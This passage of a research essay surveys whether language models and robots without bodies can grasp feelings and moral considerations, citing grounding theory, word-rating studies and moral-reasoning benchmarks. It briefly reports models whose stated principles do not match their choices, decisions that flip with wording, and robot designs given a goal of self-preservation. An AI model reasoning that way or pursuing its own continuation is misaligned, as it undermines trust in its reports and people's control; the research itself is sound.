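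If a pure thinker could also exchange messages, it could learn words such as "Obama" and "water" from other speakers and use them to think about the man and the liquid. But Chalmers holds that it could not fully possess concepts such as *red*, *loud* or *painful*. It would rely on speakers who know more to use these words, as Mary does with "red" in her black-and-white room, and as many people do with "elm" when they cannot tell an elm from a beech.

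Chalmers does not discuss moral words, but his account suggests that a pure thinker would grasp some parts of them better than others. A cruel person makes someone suffer and either enjoys it or doesn't care. The thinker could understand causing something and disregarding it, but would have to rely largely on other people's descriptions of suffering and enjoyment. Language can convey more of the structure of shame. An ashamed person believes she has fallen short of some standard, minds who knows about it and wants to hide. Much practical advice depends on this structure. For example, a nurse who scolds a patient for wetting the bed makes him less likely to call her next time.

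The missing part may not affect the thinker's answers. Chalmers argues that an ideal Mary could not answer any new questions about red after leaving her room, though she might answer the old ones faster. He adds that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on law exams and similar tests as the version that also took images. But a language model, unlike Mary, has only what people wrote down, and law exams contain few questions about how things feel.

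### Borrowing words from people who have felt things

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world, leaving aside whether the model understands anything. They draw two conditions from philosophical work on how brain states represent things. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have acquired the function of carrying that information, through selection or learning, because otherwise it could never be wrong. A nerve cell that evolved to detect edges makes a mistake if it fires when no edge is there, but smoke has no such function, so smoke without fire is not a mistake.

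Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the first condition through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because we learned about it, through teachers and newspapers, from people who have. A model trained on human text is connected to uranium in the same way. The second condition is harder to meet, since predicting the next token only requires a model to match text. They think that training on human feedback lets models meet it. If raters reward true answers, a model that says something false about uranium fails at something it was trained to do.

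They hold that neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a system's states to be about things in the world. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict these recordings. The network would link the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But like a language model, it would have learned from records of people's dealings with the world rather than its own, so these links alone would not explain how any of its states came to be about footballs.

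By this reasoning, a model's states could refer to shame, because its training text comes from people who have felt it. The second condition, however, works less well for moral words. Raters can check a statement about uranium against a measurement, but they can check one about cruelty only against their own or other people's judgement. Training therefore gives the model the function of matching what its raters find cruel. If they came from a slave-owning town, the model would learn to refer to something other than cruelty, or to be reliably wrong about it. Referring to something also requires very little knowledge of it. A four-year-old who says that his grandmother has leukaemia is referring to leukaemia, even if he knows only that it is an illness.

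Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here but thinks the problem remains unsolved. Harnad's objection is more useful to the skeptic. He accepts that people learn many words from descriptions. Someone who has never seen a zebra can learn the word from "a horse with stripes", but only because she already knows what horses and stripes look like. The patients who had never felt physical pain could similarly build up an idea of it from grief and fear. A language model has no feeling to start from. If Harnad is right, only someone who has had other feelings can learn about a new one from text.

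Adding cameras to a language model might not help. Alberts (2022), in *Is it possible not to cheat on the Turing Test?*, distinguishes weak grounding, in which engineers link words to images or other data, from strong grounding, which reproduces how human bodies and minds make sense of things. Drawing on research on embodied cognition, she includes affect in strong grounding because perception and movement alone do not explain why anything attracts or repels us. She thinks more data and computing power will not produce understanding in the full human sense without this closer imitation of biology.

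### Rating words by how they feel

How far a system without feelings can get is partly an empirical question. Most of the relevant experiments test what *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) calls relational grounding, which concerns how representations relate to one another. They do not test reference. A model does well on relational grounding if, for example, it connects "shame" and "blushing" as closely as people do.

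In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) compared ratings of 4,442 English words by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with existing human ratings on 18 scales. Some scales concern emotion, such as how good or bad a thing is. Others measure how much people experience it through, for example, touch or moving their legs. The models received instructions that matched those for the human raters.

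The models' ratings were closest to people's on emotion and related scales, such as how exciting something is or how easy it is to imagine. The median correlation with human ratings on these scales was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4, and both models exceeded 0.90 on how good or bad a thing is. The median for scales about the senses and movement was only 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4. The title of the version published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025 makes the same contrast.

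A skeptic who thinks text cannot convey feelings might have expected the opposite. One likely reason is that people constantly write about whether things are good or bad, but rarely mention which limb they use, because their readers already know. GPT-4 also matched individual people's ratings of interoception about as well as those people matched one another.

Xu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 partly because it was also trained on images. Its gains were largest on scales that correlate with vision in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to picture. But the two models differed in many ways that OpenAI did not disclose, and later results fit this explanation poorly. In a 2026 study, visual ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that also accepts images, did not correlate positively with people's.

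That study, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026), tested whether further training could correct such errors. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on a separate set of 1,572. They measured the distance between each pair of words in people's ratings and in the model's, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation rose from 0.19 before the training to 0.72 after it. For "shouter", the original model gave nearly the same rating on every dimension, while the trained model gave high ratings to hearing and mouth movements, as people do.

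Training on Dutch ratings also raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model had not simply memorised its answers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's ratings of movement improved as well. But another version, trained on questions and answers instead of ratings, got only slightly better at rating words. This suggests that the knowledge was tied to the form of the task, whereas a person who has tasted a lemon can use that experience both to rate words and to answer questions.

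Much simpler systems can also recover part of this information from text. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected word ratings from Mandarin speakers and used simple regression to predict them from text-based representations. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.62 across 11 senses and kinds of movement. For 39% of the words, the strongest rating was for interoception, which suggests that people connect much of their ordinary vocabulary with the inside of their bodies.

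Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, used a program to predict which senses or parts of the body invented words would suggest. It predicted, for example, that "caeduseousness" would suggest internal sensations. They then asked 281 students to pick, from lists of seven such words, the three that best fitted a given sense or part of the body. The students' choices agreed with the program's predictions most closely for internal sensations (interoception), with a correlation of 0.73, but five of the 11 categories showed no significant agreement. Spelling may explain some of the success. Students more often chose words containing "tion" for internal sensations, and English uses that ending for many abstract nouns, including "emotion" and "frustration". The program could have learned this spelling pattern without learning anything about the sensations themselves.

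### What comes to mind first

A person who hears the word "humiliation" may think of a hot face or a particular classroom before anyone asks how it feels. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested whether language models respond to abstract words in a similar way.

Researchers gave 21 language models 293 abstract nouns and asked for the four properties, situations or associations that came to mind most spontaneously for each. The instructions came from an earlier study of German speakers, with the words translated into English. They gave "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Another language model then sorted the answers into four categories. "Hug" counts as something people sense or do, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state, and "sun" as a verbal association, meaning a word linked to the concept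 by theme or abstract meaning. When two of the researchers sorted a sample themselves, the results hardly changed.

The models gave fewer internal states and many more verbal associations than people did. The table shows the results for people and three leading models of early 2026.

| | Internal states | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) |
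| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The correlations measure whether a model gives each kind of answer for the same words as people do. A model could mention internal states as often as people and still score badly if it mentioned them for "theory" and not for "grief". The ceiling estimates how well two separate groups of people would agree. The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 0.375. Larger models did not reliably score higher, since a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters came second and a Gemma model with 27 billion came last.

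Part of the gap in this experiment could come from comparing English answers with German ones. But Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap in a second experiment with different instructions and 235 abstract words, where the best model reached 0.37 against a ceiling of 0.92. The models matched people better on concrete words, though still far from perfectly. On abstract words, the models' answers were much closer to one another than to people's answers.

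Chlapanis and colleagues then asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they related a word to human emotion, from 1 to 7. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people, against a ceiling of about 0.87. The largest models did well on the senses, where GPT-3.5 had struggled, but most remained weak on movement. Even small models rated emotion and other internal matters fairly well.

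These results are compatible because in the rating task the model is asked directly how much emotion a word involves, while in the association task it has to bring up emotion unprompted. The gap in performance remained when Chlapanis and colleagues compared the two tasks on the same 93 words and the three categories they share. On average, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating words and 32% when listing associations.

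Asking the models for up to 12 properties instead of four did not make them list the missing internal states. Telling them to recall times they had personally experienced the thing made their answers less like people's. Telling them to write what an ordinary person would think of improved Claude's and Gemini's scores slightly, but the best was still only 0.34.

Post-training seems to cause some of the gap, so the lack of a body may not explain all of it. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two small models with their base versions, which had only learned to predict text. Given the same three examples to follow, both base models matched people better, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.45 against 0.37 and 0.36, and both mentioned internal states more often. The lack of a body can't explain this difference, because none of the models has one. The examples can influence what a base model writes,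 which may have affected the comparison, but the results suggest that teaching a model to be a helpful assistant makes its associations less human.

The gap might matter on the ward. If the junior nurse asks how it feels to be tied to a bed, a model can describe it at length. If she asks for the cheapest way to prevent falls, the model may mention the patients' fear late or not at all. *The Grounding Gap* does not test this, and listing words associated with "justice" is very different from giving advice. Developers also train models to consider people's feelings when giving advice. Unusual associations are not necessarily worse, either. An undertaker's associations with "death" probably differ from most people's, but that doesn't mean he understands it less.

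### Emotion inside the network

Chlapanis and colleagues looked inside two of Google's Gemma 3 models to find out whether a model has information about feelings that it fails to use. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as words for relatives.

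Chlapanis and colleagues collected 425 nouns and had another model write ten riddle-like sentences ending in each. They removed the last word of each sentence and recorded which features were active just before the Gemma model would supply it. If a feature responded to at least five nouns from one category, such as internal states, they checked how well its activity followed people's ratings of other words. For most of the rating scales, the best feature's activity correlated with those ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. One such feature responds to emotions and motives, both pleasant and unpleasant.

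Chlapanis and colleagues also changed the smaller model's behaviour by holding a feature at a high level while the model listed properties. Turning up a feature for internal states increased the share of answers about internal states by about nine percentage points, and turning up a social feature increased social answers by about fifteen. The features therefore affect what the model writes, which makes it less likely that the models leave out internal states for lack of information about them. But some features also responded to unrelated words, and the researchers regard the findings as exploratory because both models belong to one family. They add that forcing a feature up overrides the model's ordinary processing and does not close the gap with people.

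Larger models contain similar representations. Chlapanis and colleagues report that Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, 2026). A direction here is a pattern across the network's internal numbers that can be stronger or weaker. In 2025, other researchers identified components in language models that they could use to control how much emotion a model expressed.

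If a threatening message activates a pattern for fear in a language model, and the pattern then changes what the model does, the pattern plays a small part of the role that fear plays in people. A functionalist may find this more interesting than fluent writing about fear. The rest of the role is missing, or at least nobody has found it. In an animal, fear protects a body that can be harmed, and it lasts long enough to make the animal avoid the same place a week later. A representation of fear can also affect what someone writes without that person being afraid, as when a calm novelist keeps track of how frightened her heroine is.

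### What people do not write down

These experiments count against the broadest version of the no-substitute premise, which holds that text supplies nothing that a living body supplies. A system with no needs can learn from text which experiences people find good or bad, and roughly how strongly they associate a word with sensations inside their bodies. Harnad may be right that such a system has no feelings of its own to connect the words to, but it has still learned a great deal about how feelings relate to words and to one another.

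A narrower version of the argument holds, because some people write very little about what they feel. Someone as confused as the man on the ward can't describe it at the time and may remember only fragments afterwards. Staff will write most of the record of what happened to him, noting that he was agitated and what they gave him for it. Babies and people with advanced dementia leave even less of an account. The older nurse has never had dementia, but she can start from her own fear on waking in a strange room and imagine being unable to work out where she is. A model has to start from accounts of fear by people who were well enough to write them.

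Besides supplying information, a body may bring it to mind when it is needed. The nurse's sore wrists remind her that straps hurt, so she does not have to search her memory. The lists of properties suggest that models mention internal states less readily than people do, even when they have the relevant knowledge. Further training might correct this, as it did for ratings, and a machine that reliably thought of the patient's fear would not need a bodily reminder.

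None of this is evidence that a model feels anything, because training would favour the same descriptions and internal features whether or not it did. Representing fear and shame helps a network predict text, and developers then reward the network for responding to them well.

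## How well current AI systems handle moral cases

A model's knowledge of fear and shame helps the junior nurse only if the model applies it to her patient. Researchers have tested language models on thousands of moral cases. The results conflict, partly because the tests measure different things.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers et al., Nature, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Many of these researchers now use this distinction. A model that advises against the straps performs well, but it is competent only if it does so because the man is terrified and gentler measures remain. Its advice would then change if those facts changed, but not if the nurse described them in a different order. The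 skeptic's argument requires more than this, since a model could be competent without caring about the man or ever having been afraid.

Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing for competence. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Its training text probably includes the standard dilemmas and much of what philosophers have said about them, so a good answer may just repeat that commentary. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that testers need questions the models have not seen. One of the team's examples involves artificial insemination and family relationships so complicated that few texts can have discussed them.

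Another difficulty is that a case involves many considerations, and the context determines which ones matter. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party. A competent model has to take the party into account and ignore irrelevant details, such as whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Yet models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice.

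The last difficulty is moral pluralism. Norms vary between cultures and between professions, so grading with a single answer key will count some reasonable answers as wrong. The team suggests the world may need an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. May does not think any current system is morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

### Advice that people rate highly

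In the best-known favourable result, Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Earlier, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that people rated a model's explanations of why an act was wrong above those written by other people, although they could often tell which were the model's. The difference in ratings was larger for acts that harmed someone than for breaches of convention.

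These ratings show how good the advice seems to readers. Readers can judge whether it is clear and considerate, but they don't learn whether it would have worked or why the model gave it. Still, the results would surprise someone who expected a system without feelings to sound callous about harm.

### Two readings of MoReBench

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the reasoning behind an answer. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, some of them everyday ones, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked to show she cares. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy listed at least 20 things that a good analysis should do or avoid, and a second expert reviewed the list. The 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria, weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. Another language model then checked which criteria a model's analysis met.

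Chiu and colleagues mainly assessed the steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. These steps met about 80% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but on average fewer than half of those on weighing conflicting considerations. Larger models did not reliably score higher than smaller ones, and success at mathematics or programming did not predict success on the moral cases. When the researchers told models to reason within a particular moral theory, the models averaged about 65% with Kant's ethics and with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58% with Aristotle's virtue ethics.

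Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute most of this apparent weakness to the test. The philosophers had listed everything a good analysis might contain, while the models had each written a single analysis, which could be good without covering the whole list. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write lists like the philosophers'. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 84 to 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists. The same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68 to 72%.

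The models also raised points that the philosophers had left out. In a comparison on dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, eleven models produced more than twice as many unmatched points as the philosophers did. Of the unmatched points about humiliation or shame, 47 came from the models' lists and 4 from the philosophers'. This is surprising because models in the word-association experiments seldom mentioned inner states unless asked. Asking models to list everything that matters may be enough to make them mention these states.

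Zhu and Lazar argued that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. When the 44% of criteria that failed this rule were rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The first part of this argument is persuasive, because comparing a list with an essay was unfair to the essay. The rewriting is weaker evidence, because GPT-5.4 decided which criteria to loosen and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, and both were among the models being tested. Looser criteria are also easier for any model to meet. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

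Small models did almost as well at writing lists. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters covered 81 to 86% of the philosophers' content, and two of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test on which these models score about the same can show that a system knows the usual moral considerations, which no program did in 1972, but it reveals little about which systems use them well. A facsimile of moral reasoning could produce a long list that mentions honesty, everyone affected and the effect on trust, and that list would match much of what a philosopher writes about almost any dilemma.

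The models did differ in their ordinary answers, where the small ones scored only 54 to 58%. The small models apparently left out considerations that they could identify. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations and organising them into a sound answer are different abilities. They add that a score of 60% cannot be compared with a person's, because no people did the same task. However, the original study suggests that good human answers also fall well short of full marks. Chiu and colleagues had experts write deliberately good analyses of about 500 words, and these averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1.

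### Finding what matters amid distractions

MoReBench and the advice studies gave models cases written to make the morally relevant details easy to find. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical abilities of language models and found that the vast majority did the same. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) explains how this helps the models. Case writers leave out incidental details such as the weather, so whatever remains is probably relevant. They also choose verbs such as "steal" or "lie" that signal what is wrong, and end with a question that asks for a moral judgement.

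In the first of two experiments, six AI models and some members of the public answered questions about 12 published moral cases. They listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, said why each mattered, reached a judgement and named any further information they would want. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs, without being given a correct answer. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and several did better.

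For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest gap, with a log-odds of −0.35, which means assessors would prefer the ordinary person's answer about 59% of the time. Once a model had picked out some features, its reasons and conclusions were as good as people's.

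That gap is modest, and the other three models did not fall behind. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers to each case, which made the comparison harder for the models. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, so either philosophical training does not help with such cases or the assessors could not recognise when it did. All six models are now several generations old. But the experiment shows that a tidy case can hide a weakness, and tests that use only tidy cases would not reveal whether newer models still have it.

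Shaw and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhu and Lazar summarise, found that irrelevant emotional detail could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that models had a stronger bias towards inaction than people do. Most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the question changed from "Should I stay?" to "Should I leave?"

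### Lofty reasons and unstable choices

A model can also give good reasons that have little to do with its choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for this using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. A person thinks about avoiding punishment at the lowest stages, rules and other people's expectations at the middle stages, and universal principles at the highest. The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including Kohlberg's own about Heinz, who could save his dying wife by stealing a drug. Another model assigned each answer to a stage.

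The two highest stages of moral development accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% of people's. The models' share hardly varied with the dilemma, the model's size or the wording of the request. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism, meaning that training has taught the models to talk like people of mature judgement without going through the development that produces it. But reasoning like the average adult would not in itself make a model more competent, and most moral philosophers would presumably also give answers at the highest stages.

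A more worrying finding is that some models, such as Llama 4 Scout, argued from high principles and then chose an action that fitted a lower stage, though most models' reasons and choices broadly agreed. The mismatches are also hard to be sure of, because Kohlberg scored people's reasons and not their choices. He thought someone could defend either stealing the drug in the Heinz dilemma or refusing to steal it at any stage.

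Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested only whether a model's choices are consistent, without judging its reasons. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models three simulated jobs. In one, the model works in technical support and has instructions to recommend an upgrade to customers whose plan does not suit them. A confused elderly customer has already turned the upgrade down because of her budget. The researchers wrote the scene in five wordings, each with five prices, and ran every combination 100 times.

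Some models responded sensibly to price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost very little and in 2% when it would take up to half the customer's pension. But changing only the wording shifted how often eight of the nine models made a given decision by more than 50 percentage points in at least one of the three jobs, and by 99 points in the worst case. Wording might also sway an undecided person, though hardly from almost never making a choice to almost always making it. However, the models had to choose immediately between two actions, and there were only three scenarios.

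Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested a more basic property, transitivity. If a model rates wounding bystanders as worse than destroying a temple, and destroying the temple as worse than betraying an ally, it should also rate wounding bystanders as worse than betraying the ally. Otherwise, no ranking of the acts from most to least wrong can explain the model's choices.

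The researchers compared seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, in all 21 possible pairs. For each pair, they showed a model two short descriptions, asked which act was worse and recorded the probability of each answer. They tested five models at six levels of severity, with the descriptions in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices. A set passed the weak test if the seven wrongs could be ranked so that, in every pair, the model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to the higher-ranked wrong being worse. The strict test required at least 0.9.

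Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak test and 8 passed the strict one. This is far from random, although Wasson and colleagues treat it as a poor result. Seven items can be ranked in 7! = 5,040 ways, while 21 two-way choices have 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) possible outcomes. Coin flips would therefore pass the weak test only about once in 400 tries.

The effect of order is harder to justify. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which description came first changed either the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. Averaging all the results made four of the five models seem to share a ranking much like most people's, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. None of the separate sets matched that ranking, so studies that report only averages may credit models with values they do not consistently apply.

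People's moral judgements also depend on order, and the study did not compare the size of the effect in people and models. It tested the models with their reasoning switched off, so each had to answer in its first word, but most people now use models that work through a problem before answering.

### Norms in first-person video

All these tests use text, where language models should be strongest. Skeptics who stress the role of the body would expect models to do worse on scenes that nobody has put into words. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such scenes, using 1,077 short videos recorded with wearable cameras. In one, a hiking companion is stuck in mud. The person with the camera could step in and help, keep a polite distance and offer encouragement, or get to dry ground first and help from there. The model has to choose the best next action and the best reason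 for it. The full test has 1,853 such questions.

People chose both the right action and the right reason 92% of the time. The best model scored 45% in the first results, in early 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score, 54%, in a revision later that year. It scored 22% when given only the questions, so it was using the video. Rezaei and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions. More than 70% of the errors were about norms, such as misjudging which of two norms should take priority, and fewer than 25% were about what was in the scene.

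The human score partly reflects the study's design, since the researchers kept answers on which people agreed and discarded questions that models could answer without the video. Everyone who checked the answers was American. The models also received no sound and only one frame per second. Even so, the 38-point gap is too large for these details alone to explain.

In the latest retest, from July 2026, Jung, Lee and colleagues gave 543 of the questions to Gemini 3 Flash, which chose the right action 63% of the time (*EgoGapBench*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash had done so 59% of the time on the full set. Stronger models have come out since and may do better, but this is slow progress compared with mathematics or programming over the same period.

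The researchers then replaced one of the options with another person's action in the video, and accuracy fell to 32%. They suspected that the model was losing track of whose action it had to choose. To check, they built their own test of 1,000 questions from ordinary photographs. One photograph shows a baseball game from behind home plate, where the umpire stands. A model asked what it should do next from that position chose to hold the bat ready, because it could see the batter doing so.

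A person who had not helped build the test got 94.5% of a sample right, while GPT-5.4, the best model, got 66%. GPT-5.4 scored 94% when the right answer was to watch or wait, but only 51% when it was to act.

### A lunch queue in three versions

The same dilemma can be easy or hard for a model depending on how it arrives. Here it is as a tidy case:

> A school tells canteen staff to take back the lunch of any child whose account is empty. A nine-year-old with an empty account reaches the till with a hot meal. Taking it would leave him hungry and humiliate him in front of his friends. What should the worker do?

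Nearly any current model's answer will be that she should let him eat and speak to his parents later. The two main reasons are already in the description of the case, in the words "hungry" and "humiliate".

With distracting detail, the case might read like this:

> It is Tuesday and the new card reader is slow. The head teacher emailed last week about £1,140 in unpaid lunches, and two parents who always pay have complained. The fish has run out. A boy puts down a plate of pasta and the screen shows his balance as minus £2.60. He says he isn't really hungry. Behind him, two boys have stopped talking.

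A good answer depends on noticing that a child who has queued for pasta is probably hungry, and that he has said otherwise because the two boys are listening. A model could easily take him at his word, or write at length about fairness to the parents who pay because the sum of £1,140 looks important. A current model may well notice both things about the boy, since fiction has many hungry children who say they aren't. The models that fell behind in Kilov's second experiment would have been more likely to miss them.

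Suppose the worker wears a camera that shows the model what she sees. A red light comes on. The boy slides his tray back a few centimetres and glances over his shoulder. At the next till, a colleague lifts a girl's tray and tips the food into a bin. The best response is to nod the boy through without a word. At one picture per second, the model may miss the glance. A model that makes the mistake Jung and colleagues describe will tip the boy's lunch into the bin because the colleague in the picture is doing that with the girl's.

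### Missing bodies and ordinary faults

A skeptic may say that the canteen worker understands the glance because she has felt her own face flush with embarrassment in a queue. This explanation fits some of the failures much better than others.

If a model misses the glance because the software sampled too few frames of the video, that is an engineering fault. Another ordinary cause is unfamiliar footage. According to the survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), models that do well on third-person video get much worse with first-person video. One model recognised the object in a clip 74% of the time but the action only 47% of the time, because it had learned to rely on objects. Training a related model to distinguish similar actions raised its action score by 34 points.

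Training also explains the preference for "no", which Cheung and colleagues traced to post-training. In a blog post about its own test of twelve leading models, RIET Lab attributes a large share of the low scores to the required answer format and the framing of the task. Irrelevant emotional detail can distract models, which is nearly the opposite of what their lack of a body would suggest. A system with no feelings should be hard to distract with a sad story, unless it has learned from text how such stories sway people.

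The bodily reactions that Damasio describes would draw a person's attention to buried facts, so the skeptic's argument looks more promising here. But the lack of a body cannot by itself explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble with such facts, because GPT-4o and two other models also lack bodies and found the relevant facts about as well as people did.

EgoNormia is stronger evidence because most of the errors were about what to do, not what was in the scene. The pattern also resembles that of the patients who had never felt physical pain, who did worse with video clips than with written descriptions. The resemblance is loose, since many of EgoNormia's scenes are about politeness or cooperation. When Rezaei and colleagues showed GPT-4o five solved examples from similar scenes, its score rose from 40% to 49%, so examples can supply at least part of what it lacked.

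A skeptic has a stronger argument when models' choices change with the wording. The boy is equally hungry however someone describes the queue, and a worker who cares about him has a reason to keep that in mind. Perhaps the models change their answers because nothing in the situation matters to them. But some models are more consistent than others, even though none of them has a body. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the descriptions, GPT-5.2 gave consistent results at three of the six levels of severity, DeepSeek at one and the other three models at none. Developers could also train models to give the same answer to different wordings. If that worked across unfamiliar cases, there would be less reason to attribute the inconsistency to a lack of caring.

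Confusion about whose action to choose is the error one would most expect from a system without a body. A child learns early which hands are hers, and seldom tries to bat because another child is batting. When Jung and colleagues trained five models on an existing collection of first-person video, all five got worse at the task, and one fell from 52 to 18%. Practice on questions like those in the test helped, but not enough to match a person. The models seem to lack a position in the scene from which they act, but a robot has one. A robot working in a canteen could constantly practise telling its own actions from other people's, even if it never felt hunger.

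## Machines built with needs, pain and an upbringing

A canteen robot would have a position from which to act but very little at stake in the canteen, because its owners charge it, repair it and eventually replace it. Several groups of researchers largely agree with the skeptic that values depend on needs and feelings, and conclude that engineers should build machines that have both.

### Soft bodies and artificial pain

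Damasio, whose somatic marker hypothesis gave bodily feeling a role in human choice, made the best-known proposal with his colleague Kingson Man. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes giving a machine at least one goal of its own, to keep itself in working order. A chess program, by contrast, pursues its programmers' goals. Signals about how well the machine was doing would then serve as its feelings.

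An ordinary robot has little use for such signals. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that people keep robots wired, powered and at a comfortable temperature, and that paper cuts don't threaten a metal robot. Man and Damasio would therefore build robots from soft materials full of sensors. A cut in the skin would endanger the parts beneath it, so the robot would have to detect the cut and respond. They expect such a robot to find its own ways of staying safe and, in the process, to discover its basic values.

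They know that stories about self-preserving robots tend to end badly for people, so they propose giving the robot two rules, "feel good" and "feel empathy", with a fixed link between its feelings and those of others. Nearly all of the robot's moral behavior would depend on the second rule. A soft body does not supply that rule, since a mosquito also has a soft, vulnerable body and maintains it in ways that harm other animals.

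Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, hopes to give robots empathy through bodily pain. *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics* (Asada, 2019) sets out his hypothesis in five steps. Engineers first give a robot a pain system. The robot then develops something like mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same, and through them feels pain when others are hurt. Empathy and compassion grow out of this, followed by a rudimentary morality. Finally, the robot becomes a moral agent, and people owe it moral consideration in return.

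Most of what has been built so far is a touch sensor. A rubber disc containing iron particles sits above four small coils. Pressing the disc changes the coils' electrical properties, and software uses the change to calculate the force in three directions. A hammer blow produces a sharper signal than a rubbing finger. According to Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward 'feeling' pain*, Asada's group has connected touch sensors to Affetto, a robot head that resembles a child's and can signal emotions.

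*This robotic face will wince if you hit it* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2020) cites Damasio's distinction between a robot that responds predictably to a thump and one that has something like an internal feeling. In *The Making of Imago Hominis*, Yue (2022) objects that Asada offers no empirical evidence for the first two steps. Asada himself says that generating moral behaviour is "a story of fantasy" for now.

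Even if a robot could feel pain, it might not develop sympathy. The studies of pain-insensitive patients and psychopathic offenders suggest that, in people at least, feeling physical pain is neither necessary for sympathy nor enough to produce it.

### Hunger as arithmetic

A method called homeostatic reinforcement learning turns need into something a program can learn from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer decides which events earn a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the state of the body instead. Each internal variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, which is its ideal level. The animal's drive, *D*, is the distance between its present state and its set points, and the reward for an action is the amount by which drive falls:

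reward = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

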